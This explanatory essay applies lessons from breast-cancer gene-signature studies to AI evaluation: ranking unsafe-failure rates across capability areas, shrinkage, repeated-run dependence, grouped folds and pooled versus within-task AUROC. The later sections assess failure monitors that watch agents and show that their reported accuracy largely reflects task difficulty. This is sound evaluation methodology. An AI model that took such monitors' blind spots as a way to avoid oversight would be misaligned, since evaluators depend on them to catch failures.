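Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany (2006) calculated how large a study would have to be. In *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list*, they concluded that two breast cancer studies would each need several thousand patients for their lists to overlap by 50%. The idea of the method is as follows:

1. Convert each gene's correlation r with the outcome into z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)). With n patients, the noise in z has a variance of about 1/(n − 3) for every gene, whatever its true correlation.
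2. Measure the variance of z across all genes and subtract the noise variance. The remainder estimates how much the true values vary.
3. Draw a true value for each gene from a normal distribution with that variance.
4. Add fresh noise to the true values twice, to imitate two studies with n patients each.
5. List the top genes in each imitation study and count how many are on both lists.
6. Increase n until the overlap is as large as required.

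Ein-Dor and colleagues derived a formula for the result of steps 3 to 5, so they did not need simulation. For one breast cancer data set, they estimated that the genes' true scores have a variance of about 0.0045, or a standard deviation of 0.067. The standard deviation of the noise is 0.10 with 100 patients and 0.03 with 1,000. With 100 patients, noise therefore accounts for most of the differences between genes' measured scores.

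How many patients a study needs depends on what its gene list is compared with. In *Ranking Under Uncertainty* (2012, first presented in 2007), Zuk, Ein-Dor and Domany compared a study's list with the true list. Across six cancer data sets, the overlap reached about 50% at around 1,000 patients. The 2006 figure is higher because it compares two studies' lists, and two noisy lists agree with each other less than either agrees with the true list. Zuk and colleagues also found that noise damages a list of top items much more than it damages the overall order, so a ranking can put most pairs of genes in the right order and still have the wrong genes at the top.

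Jacobovic (2017), in *Are Thousands of Samples Really Needed to Generate Robust Gene-List*, disputes the method's assumptions that the true values are draws from a normal distribution and that the noise in different genes is independent. Jacobovic proves that the two cannot both hold if the expression levels and the outcome are normally distributed. The assumptions also conflict with sparsity, the common assumption that only a few genes matter.

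Jacobovic then simulated 20,000 genes, of which 100 contributed equally to the outcome and the rest had no effect. The measured correlations still looked normally distributed, so Ein-Dor and colleagues' check did not reveal the problem. The method overestimated the number of samples needed, probably by a large margin. Each relevant gene in this simulation has a true correlation of 0.1. With 1,000 samples, a simple ranking should put about 55 of the 100 relevant genes in the top 100, but assuming that the true correlations are normally distributed with the same variance gives an estimate of only about two.

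The disagreement therefore depends on whether there is a clear gap between the genes that matter and those that do not. Jacobovic's simulation has such a gap. Breast cancer seems not to, because more than a thousand genes have some relation to outcome and their correlations with it range from strong to weak without a clear break. The estimate of several thousand patients is more plausible for breast cancer than for a disease in which a few genes stand out.

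Kim (2009) tested the estimate on real patients in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*. Kim pooled eight breast cancer data sets, all from the same type of chip, to get 1,372 samples. For each sample size, Kim drew 200 random subsets, listed the 100 genes most strongly related to survival in each, and compared the lists. The average overlap was 1.33% with 100 samples and 16.56% with 600. The result supports Ein-Dor and colleagues, who had predicted an overlap of 20% with 500 to 800 samples. If anything, the figure for 600 samples is too high, because two random subsets of that size share about 44% of their patients.

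### Different genes, similar predictions

Kim also trained classifiers on the random subsets and compared their predictions for 100 patients outside the training data. The predictions agreed with one another far more than the gene lists did.

| Training samples | Average agreement between two classifiers' predictions |
|---|---|
| 100 | 83.3% |
| 200 | 91.2% |
| 300 | 94.6% |
| 500 | 96.5% |

Predictions can therefore be stable even when the list is not, but stable predictions can still be inaccurate. The lowest average error in Kim's study was 34.66%, with 500 training samples. Guessing would have given 50%, because there were equal numbers of good and poor outcomes. If two classifiers each misclassify 35% of patients and disagree on only 3.5%, they both misclassify the same 33%.

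Different genes can give the same predictions if they all reflect one underlying quantity. Suppose that each gene has a correlation of c with some common factor and that the rest of its variation is independent noise. The average of k such genes has a correlation with the factor of

c / √(c² + (1 − c²)/k).

With c = 0.3, a single gene predicts the factor poorly, but the average of 70 genes has a correlation of about 0.93 with it. The scores from two lists of 70 genes with no gene in common would therefore have a correlation of about 0.87.

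In breast cancer, the common factor is largely proliferation, the rate at which the tumour's cells divide. In *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011) showed that its influence extends even to gene signatures that have nothing to do with cancer. They first tested three such signatures, including one for the effect of laughter after a meal and one for social defeat in mice. All three were significantly associated with survival in 295 patients.

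They then compared each of 47 published breast cancer signatures with 1,000 random gene sets of the same size. Twenty-eight of the 47 signatures were not significantly better than the random sets, and 11 were worse than the median random set. Over 90% of random sets with more than 100 genes were significantly associated with survival. *Significant random signatures reveals new biomarker for breast cancer* reports similar results from 48,000 random sets on the same patients.

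Venet and colleagues built an index of proliferation from 131 genes whose expression rises and falls with a standard proliferation marker in normal tissue. When they adjusted the tumour data for this index, most of the link between the published signatures and survival disappeared. Removing the known cell-division genes from a signature did not have the same effect, because 58% of all the genes on the chip were correlated with the index.

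*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* objects that the three unrelated signatures had fairly weak associations with survival and that Venet and colleagues tested them on only one group of patients. It also objects that they counted an association in either direction, whereas a biological signature should predict in advance which patients will do worse. These are fair criticisms of the three examples, but the comparison with random sets held up in a second group of patients, where only about 30% of the published signatures beat the best 5% of random sets.

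Researchers still use random lists as a control. *Transcriptome-informed multi-modal AI for predicting neoadjuvant therapy response from breast cancer biopsies* (2026) compares its selected genes with 25 random lists of each size. The genes that individually best predicted treatment response were more correlated with one another than random genes were. This may be why longer lists of top-ranked genes brought only limited gains.

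### Ranking ten capability areas

Suppose an evaluator tests a model in ten areas, such as hacking and biology, with 30 independent runs in each. A run counts as a failure if the model behaves unsafely. The true failure rates are 10%, 12% and so on up to 28%, but the evaluator sees only the results of the 300 runs.

The standard error of the difference between the two worst areas is

√(0.28 × 0.72/30 + 0.26 × 0.74/30) = 0.115,

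or about 11 percentage points, while the true difference is 2 points. The chance of ranking the two correctly is therefore Φ(2/11.5), or about 57%, if a coin toss settles any tie. This is the same calculation that Zuk and colleagues use for two genes. With 300 runs per area, the chance would rise to 71%. Reaching 95% would take about 2,700 runs per area.

The table gives other results for the ten areas with 30 runs each.

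| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance of ranking the best and worst areas in the right order | 97% |
| Average share of the 45 pairs in the right order | 75% |
| Chance that the truly worst area ranks first | 34% |
| Average observed failure rate of the area that ranks first | 34% |
| Average true failure rate of the area that ranks first | 25% |

As with genes, the overall order is more reliable than the top of the list. The evaluator can be fairly confident that an area near the top is worse than one near the bottom, but the area in first place is usually not the worst.

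*Uncertainty in Ranking* (2021) notes that analysts typically publish ranks without any measure of uncertainty, and proposes reporting the share of all possible rankings that the data cannot rule out. The ten areas in this example can be ranked in more than 3.6 million ways. Only about six of the 45 pairs of areas would differ by more than 1.96 standard errors, so the data would be compatible with a great many of those rankings.

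The calculation also assumes independent runs. If scores in two capability areas varied as much as scores did in Qiu's study with only ten templates, the standard error of their difference would be 13 points. The evaluator would then rank the areas less reliably with 100 related problems in each than with 30 unrelated ones.

### Why the top score is too high

The area that ranks first has an observed failure rate of 34% on average, although no area has a true rate above 28%. The highest of several observed failure rates is usually due partly to luck, as is the lowest of several error estimates. Even if all ten areas had a true rate of 20%, the top-ranked area would have an observed rate of about 32% on average. A second set of runs in the top area will therefore usually give a lower rate, and the evaluator could mistake the drop for an improvement in the model.

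Shrinkage corrects the overestimate by pulling every observed rate towards the average of all the areas:

shrunken rate = average + B × (observed rate − average)

B = 1 − (noise variance / observed variance).

As in step 2 of the gene-list method, the analyst estimates the true variation by subtracting the variance expected from noise from the observed variance. In the example, the observed rates have a variance of about 87 squared percentage points, about 50 of it from noise, so B is about 0.42. The average rate is 19%, so an observed rate of 34% shrinks to 19 + 0.42 × 15, or about 25%, which matches the average true rate of the top area.

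Shrinkage leaves the ranking unchanged if every area has the same number of runs. Otherwise it can change the order, because an area with fewer runs has more noise and a smaller B, so its failure rate shrinks more. In this example, an area with 2 failures in 5 runs (40%) would shrink to about 21%, and one with 9 failures in 30 runs (30%) to about 24%.

Ten areas give only a rough estimate of B. In about one sample in seven, the observed rates would vary less than noise alone would predict, and the estimate of B would be zero. The formula would then give every area the same rate, even though the worst has nearly three times the failure rate of the best. Shrinkage can also understate the risk in an area that is much worse than the rest. If missing a dangerous area is worse than flagging a safe one, the evaluator should also check the upper end of each area's confidence interval. For 10 failures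 in 30 runs, the Wilson interval runs from 19% to 51%.

### Predictive features and causes

Ein-Dor and colleagues argued that a gene's rank does not necessarily indicate its importance in a cancer, although many researchers had hoped that the top-ranked genes would reveal what drives the disease. Several genes with known roles in cancer ranked between 92nd and 502nd in their analysis, so anyone who studied only the top 70 would have missed them. They also suggested that a gene might control the spread of cancer in only one subgroup of patients. Its rank would then depend on how many of those patients happened to be in the sample.

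The same caution applies to an activation that predicts a model's failures on 300 prompts. A different activation might rank first on another 300. Even if the same one ranked first again, it might only reflect something many activations share, such as prompt length or difficulty. *Do Two Machine-Learning Based Prognostic Signatures for Breast Cancer Capture the Same Biological Processes?* compared two leading signatures and found that only cell proliferation and its variants were significantly represented in both. Venet and colleagues stress that even this does not show that proliferation drives the disease.

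An evaluator can compare the chosen activations with many random sets of the same size. If the random sets predict failure about as well, a good score for the chosen set is not evidence that those activations matter. Dropping prompt length from the list of features would probably not remove its influence, since many activations may carry the same information. To test whether an activation causes failures, the evaluator would have to change it while the model runs and measure whether the failure rate changes. Researchers can do this with an open model but not with a gene in a patient's tumour.

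## How repeated runs and task difficulty inflate apparent accuracy

An evaluator can get 300 results by running 300 prompts once each or 60 prompts five times each. The second set usually contains less information about how the model will do on new prompts. Repeated runs can also make a failure predictor look better than it is, because a predictor that only identifies the prompt, or its difficulty, can appear to detect failing runs.

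### What counts as an independent case

Two cases are independent if, given the overall failure rate, the outcome of one doesn't help predict the outcome of the other. Runs of the same prompt are rarely independent, because a model that has failed a prompt four times will probably fail it again.

The usual measure of this dependence is the intraclass correlation r. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) defines it as the share of the total variance in results that comes from differences between tasks. Suppose a model fails half of the prompts 15% of the time and the other half 85% of the time. The failure probabilities have a variance of 0.35², or 0.1225, and the results of single runs have a variance of 0.25, so r is 0.49.

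With n runs in total and m runs per prompt, the variance of the average failure rate grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r, just as it did for Qiu's problems from the same template. The runs are therefore worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)r).

For 60 prompts run five times each, with r = 0.5, the effective sample size is 300 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or 100. The 300 runs therefore estimate the failure rate about as precisely as single runs of 100 different prompts would. Further repeats add little, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of prompts divided by r, which is 120 here.

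Measured values of r are often higher than 0.5. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems and found values of r from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.744. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. They used a fairly low temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, and a higher one would probably lower r.

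Repeated judgements by a language model can be just as redundant. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), r was between 0.50 and 0.93 on one benchmark, so ten ratings of an item were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, has 6,750 runs on 225 short scenarios. Treating those runs as independent would make the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

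Repeated runs are more useful for estimating the failure rate on these 60 prompts than on new ones, because differences between prompts add sampling error only when the estimate is meant to cover new prompts. Zhou and colleagues found that an interval calculated as if all runs were independent was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the 99 problems they had tested.

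Repeated runs also do little to keep a predictor from fitting noise. Activations recorded before the model answers are the same on every run of a prompt, so 60 prompts provide only 60 distinct rows of features. When the effective sample size falls from 300 to 100, the largest correlation expected by chance among 4,096 activations rises from 0.24 to 0.41.

### Runs of one prompt in both training and test folds

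If the evaluator assigns the 300 runs to folds at random, almost every held-out run will share its prompt with runs in the training data, so a predictor can score well by memorizing prompts.

A predictor could simply look up how often the same prompt failed in training. If each prompt had a failure probability of either 15% or 85% and four training runs, this predictor would classify 81% of the held-out runs correctly. On a new prompt, it would have nothing to look up and could only guess.

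Grouped folds prevent this. The evaluator assigns whole prompts to folds, so each of ten folds gets six prompts and all 30 of their runs. Paraphrases and translations of a prompt, and versions with different numbers, should go in the same group as the original. For instance, *Prospective Interpretation Risk* (2026) splits its data by question group so that paraphrases never appear in both training and test sets.

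Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition*, measured how much keeping all answers to a question together changes a detector's score. They generated ten answers to each question in four data sets with two models, then trained detectors to recognise false answers from the models' activations. When they split the answers at random, with 75% for training, about 94% of the questions that the model could sometimes answer correctly had answers in both the training and test sets. For one detector on one data set, the AUROC was 0.81 with the random split and 0.68 when they kept each question's answers together. Across all the detectors and data sets, the random split raised AUROC by anywhere from less than 0.01 to more than 0.13. The training and test sets were almost the same size either way, so a reader could not have spotted the problem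 from their sizes.

The effect can be small. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tested both kinds of split on questions about scientists, with several questions per person. The AUROC was 0.917 with a random split and 0.908 when all questions about a person stayed together, perhaps because two questions about one person have less in common than two answers to one question. Leakage can also lower a score. Accuracy fell below chance in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* because each test example had a near-copy with the opposite label in the training data.

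Confidence intervals need the same grouping. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) calculates its intervals by resampling questions instead of answers. It also reports that random splitting had inflated results in an earlier paper on the same model.

### Predictors that recognise a tumour's subtype

Grouped folds stop a predictor from memorising individual prompts, but it can still score well on new ones by recognising a broad category. Hess, Wei and colleagues (2011) report in *Lack of sufficiently strong informative features limits the potential of gene expression* that many early breast cancer signatures similarly got their predictive value from recognising oestrogen-receptor (ER) status and tumour grade, a measure of how abnormal the cells look under a microscope. ER-positive and ER-negative cancers differ in prognosis, drug response and how often certain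 genes are mutated, so a signature that recognises ER status can appear to predict any of these.

Among Popovici and colleagues' 130 training patients, 27 of the 50 ER-negative patients had a complete response to chemotherapy, compared with 6 of the 80 ER-positive ones. These patients form 33 × 97 = 3,201 pairs of one patient with a complete response and one without. A predictor that used only ER status and gave every ER-negative patient the higher score would rank 1,998 pairs correctly, rank 138 incorrectly and tie on 1,065, for an AUROC of 0.79. The best of Popovici and colleagues' 40 gene-expression predictors scored 0.80 on the validation patients. Of the 36 biological pathways that contributed to predicting response, 31 also contributed to predicting ER status.

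Popovici and colleagues' predictors did much worse among ER-negative patients alone, but they also had fewer training cases there. Hess and colleagues used the same sample size for each question, 91 patients split 41 to 50. In their comparison of ER-positive with ER-negative tumours, average expression of each of the top ten genes differed at least twofold. In their comparison of responders with non-responders among ER-negative patients, none of the top ten differed by even 1.2-fold, and Hess and colleagues estimated that about 40% of those ten were false positives. The smaller sample therefore doesn't fully explain the weaker signal.

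Signatures for survival had a similar limitation. *Meta-analysis of gene expression profiles in breast cancer* (Wirapati, Sotiriou and colleagues, 2008) compared nine of them on data from 2,833 tumours. All nine performed similarly, mostly by detecting proliferation. Most classified slowly dividing ER-positive tumours as low risk and almost all ER-negative tumours as high risk, so they were of little use for distinguishing prognoses among ER-negative patients.

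*Systematic assessment of prognostic gene signatures for breast cancer* found that all but one of the signatures it tested predicted the spread of ER-positive cancers in the first few years after diagnosis. Only three did so for ER-negative cancers within five years. This may be partly because most of the signatures came from groups of patients with mainly ER-positive tumours.

### Pooled and within-task AUROC

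Pooling runs of many tasks can also inflate apparent accuracy. AUROC compares every failed run with every successful one, and in most of these pairs the two runs come from different tasks. A predictor that separates hard tasks from easy ones will therefore get a high pooled AUROC, even if it cannot predict which attempt at a task will fail.

Mohsen EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues illustrate this in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* with two programming tasks from Django, a Python web framework. One agent attempted each task ten times, solving the first task nine times and the second only once. A predictor that uses no information about individual runs assigns a failure risk of 0.1 to every run of the first task and 0.9 to every run of the second. The ten failures and ten successes form 100 pairs of one failure and one success.

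| Pair | Number of pairs | Credit towards AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Failure on the hard task, success on the easy one | 81 | 81 |
| Failure on the easy task, success on the hard one | 1 | 0 |
| Failure and success on the same task | 18 | 9, because all are ties |

The pooled AUROC is 90/100, or 0.90. The within-task AUROC, which uses only the 18 pairs from the same task, is exactly 0.5.

In general, if w is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same task and the same model,

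pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × AUROC for all other pairs.

In the Django example, w is 0.18, but it shrinks as the number of tasks grows. For 60 prompts run five times each, with failure probabilities of 15% and 85%, w is about 0.007. When each prompt has only one run, as in the running example, w is zero, so even a perfect AUROC would not show that a predictor can tell one run of a prompt from another.

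### Monitors that watch an agent at work

EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues applied this split to large public collections of agent runs. The first two in the table cover software repair, and the third covers ten kinds of work. The fourth, which they used to study activations, contains attempts by two open models at the same 500 software tasks.

| Collection | Runs | Tasks | Models | Model–task combinations with both passes and failures |
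|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 80,036 | 3,591 | 3 | 22.0% |
| SWE-rebench | 67,074 | 6,306 | 1 | 27.6% |
| LiveClawBench | 6,834 | 134 | 17 | 21.9% |
| Latent Programming Horizons | 10,000 | 500 | 2 | 40.6% and 34.8% |

More than 99.93% of the pairs used to compute the pooled AUROCs compared different tasks or different models. In LiveClawBench, a predictor that used only the task's subject area and difficulty grade had a pooled AUROC of 0.826. Adding the model's identity raised it only to 0.845, so most of the differences came from the tasks.

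They also built a "difficulty oracle", which scores each run by how often the same model failed the same task on its other attempts. They compared it with predictors trained on what the agent had done so far. The table shows the results on the SWE-agent runs, where one turn is one step of the agent's work.

| Predictor | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's first 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
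| Agent's first 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| Agent's first 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| Agent's first 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Difficulty oracle | 0.945 | 0.500 |

The oracle is exactly at chance within a task because it treats every run of the task alike. (For this score, EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues used the failure rate over all the runs, which is the same for each of them.)

Other researchers' monitors did no better early on. EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues rebuilt one called Automata and nearly matched its published pooled AUROC on complete runs, with 0.806 against 0.799, but its within-task AUROC after one turn was 0.507. EarlyEval, another monitor, had a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 before the agent had done anything, but a within-task AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.52 after one step. Linear probes on activations averaged 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other, although the activations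 contained enough information to identify a task's software project almost perfectly. Early within-task scores were mostly between 0.50 and 0.55.

The signal grew stronger as runs went on, even with short runs excluded. Among SWE-agent runs of at least ten turns, within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. Failures were also easier to predict for weaker models. In LiveClawBench, within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest of the 17 models but below 0.5 for the two strongest.

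EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed budget of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, to find out how good a monitor would have to be. With one of the open models and a budget of two million tokens, choosing tasks by their estimated chance of success per token solved 162 tasks, compared with 53 when the agent took the tasks in turn. On 250 tasks with the other model, adding a monitor that stopped unpromising runs after five turns brought no improvement at any budget.

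They then simulated monitors of different quality. Early stopping began to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of ten million tokens, and about 0.93 with five million. The monitor has to be this accurate because a false alarm stops a run that would have solved its task. On the SWE-rebench runs, even a perfect monitor did not help until the budget reached 25 million tokens.

These thresholds come from replays, not from stopping live agents, and they depend on the tasks and the budget. The strategies also used each task's average cost, which an evaluator would not know for a new task. The within-task scores describe only tasks that a model sometimes passes and sometimes fails. A score near 0.5 does not prove there is no signal. For one model, the activation experiment had enough data to rule out a within-task AUROC of about 0.55 or more, but not one of 0.53.

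Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, found the same pattern in models that reason at length about mathematics problems, using 128 problems with 256 attempts at each. A probe that read activations after the first four tokens had a pooled AUROC of 0.849. Within the 22 problems with enough failures to test, it scored 0.496. A probe trained specifically to tell attempts at the same problem apart reached only 0.556 after 32 tokens. Most of the early signal came from three problems that the model rarely failed. On two of them, the failed attempts were much shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model had answered without reasoning.

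### Hard issues, weak models and bad runs

Many public data sets contain only one run per model and task, so nobody can calculate a within-task AUROC from them. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) uses such data. Assunção also co-wrote the previous study, so the two studies are not fully independent.

They used 3,492 runs by seven recent models on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs and feature requests. Of these runs, 994 failed. Their predictors used the text of a run after 10, 20 or 40 steps, without the issue description or the name of the model. For comparison, they scored each issue's difficulty by the share of 16 other models that had failed it. The table covers the 2,840 runs still in progress at step 20.

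| Predictor | Pooled AUROC | AUROC for the same issue, different models |
|---|---|---|
| Issue difficulty | 0.924 | 0.500 |
| Which model ran | 0.567 | 0.724 |
| Difficulty and model | 0.929 | 0.718 |
| Agent's last eight steps | 0.624 | 0.604 |
| All of the agent's steps so far | 0.630 | 0.610 |

The pairs in the last column compare different models, and the predictors seem to have learned to recognise the weaker ones. They ranked 68 to 69% of the pairs correctly when the generally weaker model had failed, but only 42%, which is worse than guessing, when the stronger model had failed and the weaker one had succeeded. The results in that column therefore may not show that the agent's steps contain information about the run itself.

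Shi and Assunção then added each predictor's score to issue difficulty and model identity. They had decided in advance to treat any change in pooled AUROC of less than 0.02 as negligible, and the change was smaller than that for all 18 versions of the predictor. For the version that used all the agent's steps, it was −0.001.

To separate bad luck from difficulty, they used another set of runs, in which two older Llama models had each attempted 522 issues at least four times. Differences in issue difficulty accounted for 53% of the variance in outcomes, and run-to-run variation for 42%. Only 4.6% came from specialisation, where a model did better on particular issues than its overall ability would suggest. For a single model, these figures imply a correlation r of roughly 0.58 between runs of the same issue, so five runs of each of 60 issues would give about as much information as 90 independent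 runs.

Some of the 42% may come from random choices late in a run, which no early monitor could predict. The figure does mean that a second attempt often succeeds where the first failed, but a difficulty predictor is a poor guide to when to retry. In an invented example from Shi and Assunção, a model solves easy issues 90% of the time and hard ones 10% of the time, and the two kinds are equally common. Hard issues then account for 90% of failures. An alarm based on difficulty would flag those failures, where a retry works 10% of the time, and miss the failures on easy issues, where a retry works 90% of the time.

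The study has a narrower base than the previous one, since its main data come from one benchmark and one agent program, and its predictors used only text, not activations. Most predictors were simple classifiers based on weighted word counts, although Shi and Assunção also tried a small language model. The difficulty score depends on results from 16 other models, and those results would not be available for a newly written issue. The variance figures may not hold for current models, which are much stronger than the two Llama models.

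### Which prompt will fail, and which run

Neither study shows that failure predictors are useless. An evaluator who wants to know which prompts a model will fail on needs a good difficulty predictor, and comparing different prompts is the right way to test it, provided that the folds are grouped. Such a predictor can help decide which answers to check or which tasks to give to a stronger model. But if it uses only information available before the run starts, it gives every run of a prompt the same score and cannot forecast which run will fail.

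Runs of one prompt are easier to tell apart once the model has finished answering. In Sharma and colleagues' study, detectors that used activations from complete answers had within-question AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.88. The researchers labelled an answer false if its wording was too far from a reference answer, so some of this signal may reflect phrasing rather than truth. Still, these scores are far above those of the early monitors. Such detectors can help choose among finished answers, but they cannot save the computation needed to produce them.

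| Decision | Cases the predictor must tell apart | Score to report |
|---|---|---|
| Which prompts to check | Different prompts | AUROC across prompts, with grouped folds |
| Which prompts to check within one topic | Different prompts on that topic | AUROC from pairs within the topic |
| Whether to stop a run | Runs of the same prompt | Within-task AUROC at the moment of the decision |

The second row corresponds to predicting chemotherapy response among ER-negative patients alone. If the 300 prompts in the running example mix easy trivia with hard mathematics, a probe could score well just by recognising mathematics. It would then do little to help find the mathematics problems that the model fails. The evaluator can check for this by counting only pairs of prompts on the same topic.

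Measuring within-task AUROC requires repeated runs, and a few hundred runs give only a rough estimate. If an evaluator runs 60 prompts five times each and the failure probabilities are 15% and 85%, about 33 prompts would have both passes and failures, giving around 150 usable pairs. By a formula in EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues' study, a worthless monitor's score would then have a standard deviation of about 0.057, so it could easily fall anywhere from 0.39 to 0.61. The evaluator could recognise a monitor good enough for early stopping but could not distinguish a score of 0.55 from chance.

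## What happens when the predictor meets new prompts or a new model

Cross-validation splits one collection of cases at random, so the held-out cases come from the same population as the training cases. The error estimate therefore applies to future cases only if they come from that population. But in practice, doctors use a predictor on patients at other hospitals, and evaluators use one on prompts written later or on an unreleased model.

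The simplest change is a different mix of familiar kinds of prompts. Suppose a failure predictor is wrong on 10% of trivia questions and 35% of mathematics problems. If the evaluator's 300 prompts are 70% trivia and 30% mathematics, its overall error is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 35%, or 17.5%. If users send 30% trivia and 70% mathematics, the same predictor's error is 27.5%. An evaluator who knows the new mix can correct for it by reweighting the two error rates. Reweighting does not help if users send prompts on a topic missing from the 300, or if the features no longer relate to failure in the same way.

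### Batch effects and new patients

A batch effect is a systematic difference between samples processed at different times, in different laboratories or with different supplies. Suppose a laboratory processes all the relapsed tumours in March and all the others in June, and its chips give slightly higher readings in June. A predictor could then separate the two groups perfectly using only the difference between the months. Cross-validation would not reveal this, because every fold would contain samples from both months. The predictor would do no better than chance on tumours from another laboratory.

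*Genomic-Wide Analysis with Microarrays in Human Oncology* reports that poor agreement between laboratories and between types of chip prompted the first MicroArray Quality Control (MAQC) project. The project found consistent results across sites that used the same type of chip. Low-quality samples could still make predictions worse. *Assessing affymetrix GeneChip microarray quality* describes a test that trained a predictor of chemotherapy response on 96 breast cancer samples, then removed the lowest-quality training samples one at a time. Predictions for 51 other patients generally improved once the worst samples were removed.

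Language-model evaluation has a similar problem with the harness, the program that gives the model questions and scores its answers. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) note in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* that changing the harness can shift a model's score on the same benchmark by more than five points. If an evaluator compares old models' scores from one harness with a new model's scores from another, part of any difference may come from the harnesses.

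The MAQC-II project tested finished predictors on new samples. The MAQC Consortium reported in *The MicroArray Quality Control (MAQC)-II study of common practices* (2010) that 36 teams built more than 30,000 predictors from six data sets. The teams predicted 13 outcomes, including liver damage in rodents and the course of three human cancers. Each outcome had a validation set collected independently of the training set (*The top-scoring 'N' algorithm*).

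*Selecting a single model or combining multiple models for microarray-based classifier development* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2011) reports a correlation of 0.927 between cross-validated and external scores across 8,320 of the predictors. But the 13 outcomes differed greatly in difficulty, which alone can produce a high correlation. *Maximizing biomarker discovery by minimizing gene signatures* gives external scores for two of the breast cancer outcomes, using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions.

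| Outcome | Average external score | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Complete response to chemotherapy | 0.27 | −0.25 to 0.39 |
| ER status | 0.71 | 0.50 to 0.79 |

If the cross-validated scores had the same averages and spreads as these external scores but did not indicate which predictor was better within either outcome, the correlation across both outcomes together would still be about 0.78. Much of the 0.927 may therefore reflect only that cross-validated scores differ between an easy outcome and a hard one, which fits the evidence from repeated samples of 50 patients.

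The patients also differed between the training and validation sets of the MAQC-II breast cancer data. *Discovering Pair-wise Synergies in Microarray Data* reports a complete response in 33 of the 130 training patients (25%) and 15 of the 100 validation patients (15%). The share of ER-negative tumours does not explain this drop, because it was almost the same in both groups (38% and 39%). Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 18.

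A lower response rate also makes a positive prediction less reliable. If a predictor flags 80% of responders and 20% of non-responders, 58% of the flagged patients respond when the overall response rate is about 26%, but 41% do when it is about 15%. An evaluator would see the same effect after moving from prompts the model often fails on to prompts it rarely fails on.

### From 78 patients to a trial of 6,693

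The 70-gene breast cancer signature shows how much work it can take to establish that a predictor is useful outside its original sample. Van 't Veer and colleagues derived it from 78 patients in 2002. Later that year, Marc van de Vijver and colleagues applied it to 295 patients at the same hospital. Women with the poor-prognosis signature developed distant metastases at about 5.1 times the rate of the others. But 61 of the 295 had also been in the earlier study, so the test was not fully independent.

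In 2006, Marc Buyse and colleagues tested the signature on about 300 women from five European centres. It still separated the two groups, but much less sharply, with the ratio falling to 2.3. Part of the drop may come from longer follow-up, because the signature predicted early metastases better than late ones.

The MINDACT trial tested whether doctors could safely act on the 70-gene result, which its ability to separate patients by risk does not establish. The trial enrolled 6,693 women between 2007 and 2011 and assessed each woman's risk twice, once from the 70 genes and once from ordinary clinical information such as tumour size. When the two assessments disagreed, the trial randomly assigned which one would determine whether she was offered chemotherapy.

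The most important group was the 1,550 women with high clinical risk and low genetic risk. Fatima Cardoso and colleagues reported in 2016 that 94.7% of those assigned to no chemotherapy were alive without distant metastases after five years. The lower bound of the 95% confidence interval was 92.5%, just above the 92% minimum that the researchers had set in advance. The rate was 1.5 percentage points higher among women assigned to chemotherapy.

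With longer follow-up, the gap at eight years was 2.6 points. An exploratory analysis put it at about 5 points for women aged 50 or younger and close to zero for older women. So 19 years after the original study, the same prediction could still justify different decisions for younger and older women.

An evaluator can collect new test cases in days, so validation need not take nearly as long. But the trial tested what happens when people act on the predictions, which no measure of accuracy can show. The equivalent for a failure predictor would be to use it to choose which answers people check, and count how many failures get through.

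### Estimating a benchmark score from a few questions

Benchmark prediction, in which each case is a whole model, is the closest formal match to the gene-expression problem. The evaluator learns to estimate a full score from a few questions by using source models, which are older models with known results on every question.

The theory usually treats source models and new models as members of one population. In *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) explicitly assume that all the models are independent draws from one distribution. This assumption is doubtful for the newest models, since developers build each one to outperform the last.

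Bowyer and colleagues divide the task into two stages. The first chooses a subset of questions, using the source models alone, so that test models cannot influence the choice. A good question is relevant, meaning that passing it goes along with a high overall score. It should also add something to the questions already chosen. Both properties depend on mutual information, I(A, B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. The method starts with the most relevant question, then repeatedly adds the question q with the highest value of

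I(q, full score) / average of I(q, c) over the questions c already chosen.

For example, a question with a relevance of 0.30 and an average overlap of 0.20 with the chosen questions scores 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5. A question with a relevance of 0.20 and an overlap of 0.08 scores 2.5, so the method prefers it. Ranking questions by relevance alone did worse because it repeatedly chose questions that carried the same information.

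The second stage fits a ridge regression from the chosen questions to the full score. If X is the table of source models' results on those questions and y is the list of their full scores, both with averages subtracted, the weights are

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

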